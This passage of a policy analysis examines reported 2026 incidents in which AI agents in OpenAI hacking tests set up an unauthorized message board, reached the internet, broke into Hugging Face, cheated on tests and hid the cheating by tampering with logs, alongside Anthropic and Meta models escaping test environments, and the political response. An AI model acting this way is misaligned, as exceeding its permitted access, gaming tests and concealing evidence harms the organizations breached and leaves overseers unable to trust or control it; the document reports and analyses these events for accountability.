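- **May 12.** The first entry appeared on a message board that the agents were using without authorization.
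- **Late May.** The agents gained access to the internet. An OpenAI team saw one of them using the board and the internet without permission, but the company says nobody understood the implications at the time.
- **July.** OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its hacking tests. The agents quickly set up the message board again.
- **July 10 to 12.** The agents found and used credentials for Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models.
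- **July 19 and 20.** OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity and, a day later, connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Security staff noticed something wrong 68 days after the first message. The late-May observation matters most for judging OpenAI, because it warned the company about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and the company later resumed testing.

Liu reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told senators OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He called the Hugging Face break-in "just an offshoot" of that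 larger effort.

Other companies besides OpenAI also reported incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta had disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Another case involving Anthropic followed in October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications.

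Three companies had similar problems in one summer, which suggests a weakness in how the industry tests its models rather than one careless team. But the number of known cases is a poor guide to the real total. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Painter, worried that companies may never report many such incidents. A company that discloses four cases may also have better monitoring than one that discloses none.

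### The calls for an investigation

Contact between OpenAI and Congress began within days of the disclosure. On July 28, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to meet Senator Mark Warner that week. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and asked for hearings, which they could not schedule themselves as the minority party.

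Hawley, a Republican, had more authority because he chaired the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On September 9 he wrote to Altman to open an investigation. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that Hawley asked 16 questions, set an October 1 deadline, and requested a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies. He called it "reckless" that the company had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. He also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report.

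By then the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had also investigated, but Solender and Curi described the groups' work as incomplete and limited in scope. Hawley's request for documents was therefore an attempt to get information that neither OpenAI's report nor the outside review had supplied.

His letter also cited warnings from researchers at the AI companies. That week three Anthropic researchers had said publicly that there was a more than 10 percent chance AI would kill everyone within a decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating competitors than about safety. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WGAU, reported that lawmakers appeared to be responding to such concerns as well as to the break-in.

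On the day Hawley's investigation became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. Some of those agencies may already have had that access under the June order, but the public can't know because the framework is unpublished.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, answered both senators by saying, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened." He also said that OpenAI was strengthening its security. Evans came close to arguing that nobody else needed to investigate, but he did not say so.

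On September 29, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made the most developed proposal for an inquiry. Toh, who wrote it, wanted the government to examine systemic failures, a broader task than reconstructing one break-in. The same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the company had violated the state's computer-access law. According to Liu, the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the incident was serious. If the case is not dismissed, the court could order the company to produce documents, as courts did with the tobacco companies.

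OpenAI did not publicly answer Hawley's 16 questions by October 1, and no reply appears to have surfaced since. Neither side has to publish such correspondence, so the company may have answered privately.

### What OpenAI slowed and paused

OpenAI made its biggest concessions either before Hawley wrote to it or soon afterward, and it gave two different reasons for them. It slowed its Astra model in August under its Preparedness Framework because of what a future model might do.

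The break-in led to the second concession, the two-week training pause. Stanciuc reported on September 10 that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its frontier models until it had done more security work.

OpenAI also promised to monitor its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, during advanced training and use. Monitoring addresses the disputed conduct more directly than the pause does, because someone who had read and understood the agents' messages in May could have stopped the agents. But it works only if people can follow the reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in ways they could not fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable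 solution.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Mascellino lists Musk under his AI company, xAI, while the White House later referred to his rocket company, SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, are not on the list.

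The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
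2. **An internal team.** A separate group checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the system, receive reports from the other three layers, and make sure that the company corrects what they find.

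The structure resembles how large companies check their finances, with employees who follow procedures, internal auditors who check them, outside auditors who check again, and directors who receive the results. The accord is clearer about who should examine a company's controls than the 2023 commitments, which did not specify who would audit anything. Some of it was not new, since OpenAI already had a board safety committee.

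Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the four layers as measures that companies "should implement," which is softer than the "shall" in the statute on aircraft accidents. Mascellino notes that the signatories did commit to the measures and agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

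The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, provides for no government review of compliance, and does not require anyone to publish an audit. The auditor reports its findings to the company's directors. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the public would learn of it only if the company, the auditor or a leaker chose to disclose it, or if another law required disclosure.

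Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, had raised the question of enforcement before the White House released the text. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president used his remarks that day to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

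Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, joined Trump for the closed meeting with the executives. His presence mattered because the speaker strongly influences which bills reach a vote, and the 51 Democrats had asked for hearings in a chamber his party controlled.

### The blocked bill and the hearing

Also on September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He requested unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and his office said that Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have supported the bill. Warner said he would keep pushing for it.

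The bill's title refers to managing risk, which is different from investigating incidents. A board can set standards or give advice using whatever companies tell it. To find out what happened inside OpenAI between May and July, it would also need the power to demand records and question staff, as the Chemical Safety Board can after an explosion.

Hawley announced a bill of his own that day. Roll Call reported that it would make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user who deploys an agent to commit a crime. Such a law would give companies a financial reason to prevent break-ins, and lawsuits under it could make documents public case by case, but it would not give the public one official account of what had gone wrong.

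The next day Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI agents, which Altman had declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only on Friday, five days earlier, and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings do not replace sworn public testimony.

The five witnesses who did testify were Painter, Hobbhahn, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. None of them worked for a frontier AI company, so senators could not question anyone who had decided to resume the tests in July. Hobbhahn called the incidents "warning shots" and recommended requiring independent evaluations during development and internal use, as well as before release. Ohm said that consumer protection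 and negligence laws might already apply to the break-in, but that criminal hacking laws could be hard to use because they usually require proof of human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it was not careless.

Senators disagreed more about the drawbacks of regulation than about whether the incidents were serious. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, warned against falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried about this too, but Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. Kim said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments alone and wanted to make sure they were "not just empty declarations."

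### Which events caused which?

Many things happened in the last days of September, and the evidence for some connections between them is much stronger than for others.

The clearest link is between OpenAI's disclosure and Hawley's investigation. According to Solender and Curi, Hawley wrote that he was opening the investigation because of findings in OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, quotes his phrase "new, disturbing evidence." The voluntary disclosure therefore helped to start an inquiry instead of heading one off. Other companies could conclude that publishing less is safer.

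OpenAI slowed Astra a month before Hawley's letter, so the letter cannot have caused the slowdown. The House Democrats' letters and the publicity about Hugging Face may have influenced the decision, but so may the company's loss of control over some of its agents.

The break-ins very probably shaped the accord, which specifically mentions models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino points out that this language followed disclosures by three of the signatories. This overlap in content is better evidence of a link than timing alone, but it does not show who proposed the accord, or whether the companies signed it to satisfy Congress, to please the president or because they thought the measures sensible.

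The link between the accord and Cruz's objection is the weakest. Both happened on the same day, but the Senate was about to leave Washington until after the November election, which is enough to explain why Warner asked for a vote that week. Many Republicans had also opposed new AI rules long before the accord. The accord did not stop the hearing, either. Hawley had already invited Altman when the companies signed, and the day after the signing Hawley was still calling for new rules, against the wishes of the White House and much of his party.

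### The task force and the December deadlines

The administration also set up a milder inquiry. In early October, news emerged that a new Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Another of its purposes is to prevent excessive regulation, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

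The task force took its first "action," prompted by Anthropic's visa applications, before it had held an official meeting. It met on October 15 and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models. If the 120 days began that Thursday, they end on February 12, 2027. The third subject covers the kind of failure that led to the break-ins, but the study is about AI risk in general and does not investigate any company.

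On December 3 the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published the first dates for the accord. The table shows the commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), along with the points that remained open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What it can do if managers ignore it |
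| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict they must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if it does not meet |

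The dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask six companies whether they have hired an auditor and expect a yes or a no. The answer will not show much about safety, because a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract. The last commitment is looser than the auditor deadline, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

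Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies' controls are supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined. He also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Using the forum may be efficient, but it would also let the companies agree on a common position before they answer the government.

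Neither the White House nor any company appears to have named an auditor by December 6. Each company committed to hire its own, which implies that the companies will choose and pay the people who check them, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator," which could mean a large accounting firm with experience in corporate controls but little in AI, or a small research group such as METR or Apollo, which knows the models well but may depend on the companies for access to them. The contracts will determine what the auditor may see and whether it may speak publicly, and no company has promised to publish its contract.

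### A Congress with different leaders

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, a few weeks before the second set of deadlines. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in November that AI would top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

The change matters more for inquiries than for laws, because an investigation does not need the president's approval. A bill like Warner's would still need Trump's signature, and any senator could still refuse unanimous consent, although the new majority could schedule an ordinary vote. The House Democrats who could only write letters in August will see their party chair the committees and control their subpoenas. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, but Democrats on his subcommittee were at least as doubtful about voluntary commitments as he was.

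The companies therefore face a more serious threat of formal inquiry in December than they did when they signed the accord. If a committee in 2027 subpoenas the unredacted report on Hugging Face, the company will have to produce it, negotiate what to hand over, or defend a refusal in court.

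## Do the AI commitments fit the pattern?

The argument that AI companies have behaved like the banks and the tobacco companies has four premises: politicians were seriously considering an inquiry or a law, the companies responded with visible promises, nobody could enforce the promises, and the pressure then fell. The last premise has the least support, but it matters most because a concession is a deflection only if it lowers demand for an inquiry.

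| Premise | 2023 White House commitments | 2025 child-safety changes | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live threat | Of new rules, but hardly of an inquiry | Of both | Of both |
| Visible promises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak enforcement | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Less pressure afterwards | Not for more than a year | No | Not by early December |

The 2023 commitments could not have headed off the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, which was already under way, and no congressional committee was close to investigating the whole industry. New rules were more likely. Two months before the commitments, Sam Altman had told senators that the government should license the most powerful models. The commitments did not end the pressure for regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and in 2024 California's legislature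 passed SB 1047. The pressure eased in 2025, after the election of a president who opposed such rules. That March, Axios (2025) reported that the big AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to projecting confidence about how to beat China.

The threat was clearer in 2025. The FTC had already used its compulsory powers on OpenAI and Character.AI, and parents were testifying in the Senate. The companies' changes came too late to prevent an inquiry, but they could have limited how far it went. OpenAI's new protections did not stop California from enacting its law on companion chatbots that October, or eight state attorneys general from suing the company a year later.

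When six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, Hawley's investigation was almost three weeks old and senators were negotiating a much stricter bill. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies had reason to take the bill seriously because the negotiators included John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader.

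### The seven tests applied to AI

| Test | 2023 commitments | 2025 child-safety changes | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the complaint | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Gives outsiders unfiltered information | No | No | No |
| Costly and hard to reverse | No | Partly | No |
| Independent checks with consequences | No | No | Weak |
| Lobbying matches the promise | Mixed | Unclear | Mixed |
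| Lasts | Partly | So far | Too early to judge |
| Outcomes beat a comparison group | No comparison | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

The child-safety changes score best because parents had complained about how chatbots treated teenagers, and the companies changed that. They rate "partly" on cost because of Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. OpenAI's parental controls cost the company much less.

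The accord addresses only part of the complaint. Its controls are meant to stop models from entering other organizations' systems in the future, but it does not require any company to explain what happened in the summer of 2026.

Researchers may eventually be able to test the accord's effects by comparing the signatories' safety practices with those of Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign it. The comparison would be rough, because both companies also sell access to other developers' models and either might adopt similar controls anyway.

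### What the companies lobbied for

Observers can already compare the companies' promises with their lobbying. SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the largest models and let California sue developers over catastrophic harm. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025.

The main Senate bill of 2026 had no public text in mid-September, so companies could avoid taking a position on its wording. Their policy papers show what they thought of its central idea, a government power to block a model. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares these papers, and the last column of the table relies on that comparison.

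| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal override of state law | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Only if Congress passes a strong enough law | In favor, but its own draft bill would make blocking hard |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Asked for it in 2025, now supports state laws as a bridge to a national standard | No stated position |
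| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Asked for it in 2025, no explicit position in 2026 | Prefers that developers certify their own models |
| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Set up political groups to fight state AI rules | Against any review before release |

Elon Musk, whose company xAI also signed the accord, supported SB 1047.

There is a respectable case for overriding state law. *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, warned that companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards and reporting rules. Opponents worry about what would replace the state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn "the current floor on state AI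 legislation" into a ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026).

An override could also affect inquiries, because state attorneys general have uncovered much of what the public knows about Meta. According to one of the House draft's sponsors, the attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards.

OpenAI came closest to proposing an explicit bargain. In March 2025 it suggested that companies could voluntarily let a federal institute review their models. In return, according to Insurance Journal (2025), the government could give them liability protections, including "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security." This is unusually direct evidence that a frontier AI company hoped to exchange a voluntary measure for relief from binding rules. However, the proposal concerns laws,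 so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's attitude to inquiries.

OpenAI's position has since changed. On July 15, 2026, its chief global affairs officer praised the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar laws that then become the basis for a national standard. His statement came five days before OpenAI's security staff discovered the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot have been a response to it.

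The new strategy has won over at least one critic on one point. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for the Illinois law, which requires outside audits. But a company that helps write a law can also weaken it. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI had influenced the California and New York laws. A Massachusetts bill would go further and require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the bill.

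**Anthropic** has the strongest record of supporting binding rules, but a leaked document complicates it. In June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Several of its terms were weaker than the company's public proposals:

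- Anthropic had publicly called for an agency with the power to block dangerous models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- Anthropic had published detailed ideas for keeping evaluators independent, including assigning them to companies at random. The draft let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
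- The draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no license, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The Gujarat experiment on factory audits supports this worry.

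Hashim also acknowledged some improvements over FRONTIER, including better rules on security and on models that escape a developer's control. Anthropic had its own reason to want a judge involved, because the government had forced it to withdraw two models that June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. Anthropic announced the revision only after the leak, so it is weak evidence of what the company would have done otherwise.

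Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Google also supports annual audits, but at first these would mainly check whether a company had followed its own procedures, a weakness that Responsible Care's audits also had.

**Meta** is the most openly opposed to new rules. Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, and has offered instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in his policy essay. Meta still signed an accord that calls for an external auditor, so the auditor's contract will be a good test of whether the company takes that requirement seriously.

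### Political spending on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races.

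The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

A month later, Lehane praised New York's safety legislation on OpenAI's behalf. In September, Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord for the company. His donations were personal, and he could favor voluntary controls and oppose state laws without contradiction. Still, he had helped pay for a campaign to keep a candidate who co-wrote a similar law out of Congress, and that is relevant to judging OpenAI's promises.

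Anthropic's side also had interests to protect. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so rules that reward caution could help its business.

The spending achieved little. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's groups lost the contested race they spent the most on, putting $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline." A super PAC can have a high win rate despite such losses by spending small sums on candidates who are certain to win. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that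 AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These figures cover only congressional races, so they leave out what companies such as Meta spent on candidates for state office. They are also poor evidence about inquiries, because the New York primary came before the companies disclosed any break-ins.

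### The case against a fit

Several AI leaders asked for binding rules in 2026, whereas tobacco executives did not ask Congress to regulate cigarettes while they were promoting their youth programs in the 1990s. In *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the industry that same month to slow development of the most capable models, and that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea.

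A company can support regulation in general and still oppose each bill that would constrain it. OpenAI and Google's split from Anthropic over Massachusetts may be an example, though a company can have good reasons to reject a particular bill. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, which is the monopoly concern in Chen's title.

OpenAI's calls for regulation have changed with the political climate. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, OpenAI asked for relief from state rules in 2025, and it asked for mandatory rules again on September 9, 2026, the day Hawley opened his investigation. An executive alarmed by the summer's break-ins might have made that last request too, so the pattern does not prove insincerity, but it is a reason to wait and see what OpenAI supports when Congress next considers actual bill text.

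The companies also disclosed some of the break-ins themselves. A company determined to avoid an inquiry would have had good reason to say less, and OpenAI's report did help prompt Hawley's investigation. This is the best evidence that the commitments don't fit the pattern, but the organizations that the agents broke into might have gone public anyway, and California's law may have required a report to state officials.

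Disclosure also differs from giving investigators access, because the company still decides what to leave out. In its August account, OpenAI said staff had not grasped the significance of what they saw in May. A month later, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Basu called that report "explosive," which suggests OpenAI's own account had not made the dismissals clear. An investigator with a subpoena could ask for the warnings and the replies to them.

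Finally, some of the promises became law, which is evidence against the idea that they were meant to prevent laws. The tobacco companies' youth programs never led to similar laws. But California and New York adopted the less expensive promises, such as publishing a safety framework, and left out the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the stricter SB 1047. Illinois's audit requirement is stronger evidence in the companies' favor, or at least OpenAI's, because it adds a duty that the California and New York laws lack.

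### Was the White House holding off Congress?

The government, more than the companies, may have used the accord to try to head off Congress. The closest precedent is the Australian government's decision to have a parliamentary committee, rather than a royal commission, question the banks.

The timing of the AI commitments fits the pattern. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. On September 14, President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of an accord that was much milder than the bill. His AI adviser, David Sacks, then said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Anyone who believed this would see less need for a law.

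However, the bill was in trouble before the accord. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes among the negotiators over how far to go. House Speaker Mike Johnson had also signaled that the House would not act before the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so the White House did not need the accord to block a law that autumn. It may have wanted something to show voters, or an argument to use against Congress later. The accord's text also leaves room for future laws, which would be odd if its only purpose was to prevent them.

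If the White House did most of the preempting, the companies' signatures are weaker evidence of their own motives. A company that had seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market could have signed just to avoid a dispute with the president. Anthropic itself may have wanted more than the accord offered, since Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start."

### Did the accord reduce demand for an inquiry?

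Polls show no sign that the public was satisfied. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from two weeks before the accord, found that 76 percent prioritized safety in AI and 12 percent prioritized innovation. Only 19 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy.

Three weeks after the accord, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and stood at 61 percent among Republicans. Navigator is a progressive group, but other pollsters got similar results. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported on October 7 found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress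 Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). The day before the election, Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) also reported majority support for more regulation.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. In mid-September, half of the voters in one survey said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In October, an AP-NORC poll put the figure for Americans at 64 percent (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The 14-point difference may not be a rise, because the polls questioned different groups of people and may have worded the question differently. Navigator's comparison is better because it tracks one measure over time. But it spans ten months that included the break-ins, so the increase might have been slightly larger without the accord. Unlike the Australian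 polls on a royal commission, none of these polls measured support for an investigation.

Politicians' actions are more direct evidence. Neither Hawley nor Warner eased off after the signing. Two weeks before the accord, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had written that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," an objection that applies equally to the accord. Solender also reported that Representative Ted Lieu of California had privately urged Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI if they won the House, which they did.

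Outside critics were not persuaded either. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they receive. Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. Defenders such as Sacks presented the accord as proof that the industry could take responsibility for itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety was how companies earned trust. Neither man's reported remarks addressed what had happened at OpenAI.

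### A verdict on each episode

The 2023 commitments fit the pattern poorly. Companies made them in response to possible rules, and there was no inquiry into the industry to head off. Some companies kept many of the commitments and others few, and parts later became law.

The 2025 child-safety changes fit the pattern in their timing but not in their result, since lawsuits and an FTC inquiry continued alongside them. Character.AI's ban changed the disputed conduct and provisionally counts as a reform. OpenAI's parental controls also addressed the complaint, but teenagers could easily evade them, so the controls' value depends on how well the company's later age estimates work.

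**The 2026 accord fits the pattern most closely, but so far only as an attempt to head off an inquiry.** The threat of an inquiry was real, and the promises were prominent and unenforceable. But demand for an inquiry had not visibly fallen by early December, so the accord does not yet count as a deflection. OpenAI's training pause and its slowdown of Astra deserve separate credit because they delayed the company's work on valuable models and came before the accord.

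The companies also differ in how well they fit the pattern. OpenAI fits best because it offered in 2025 to trade voluntary review for relief from state rules, though its support for the Illinois law is evidence against this. Anthropic fits less well, with its draft bill as the main exception. Google and Meta have lobbied more openly against strict rules, so what they say is closer to what they do.

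The assessment of the accord could change in 2027. If a committee chair declines to investigate the break-ins and cites the accord as the reason, that would be strong evidence of deflection. If an auditor finds a serious fault, and the company publishes the finding and delays a model to fix the fault, the accord will look much more like reform.
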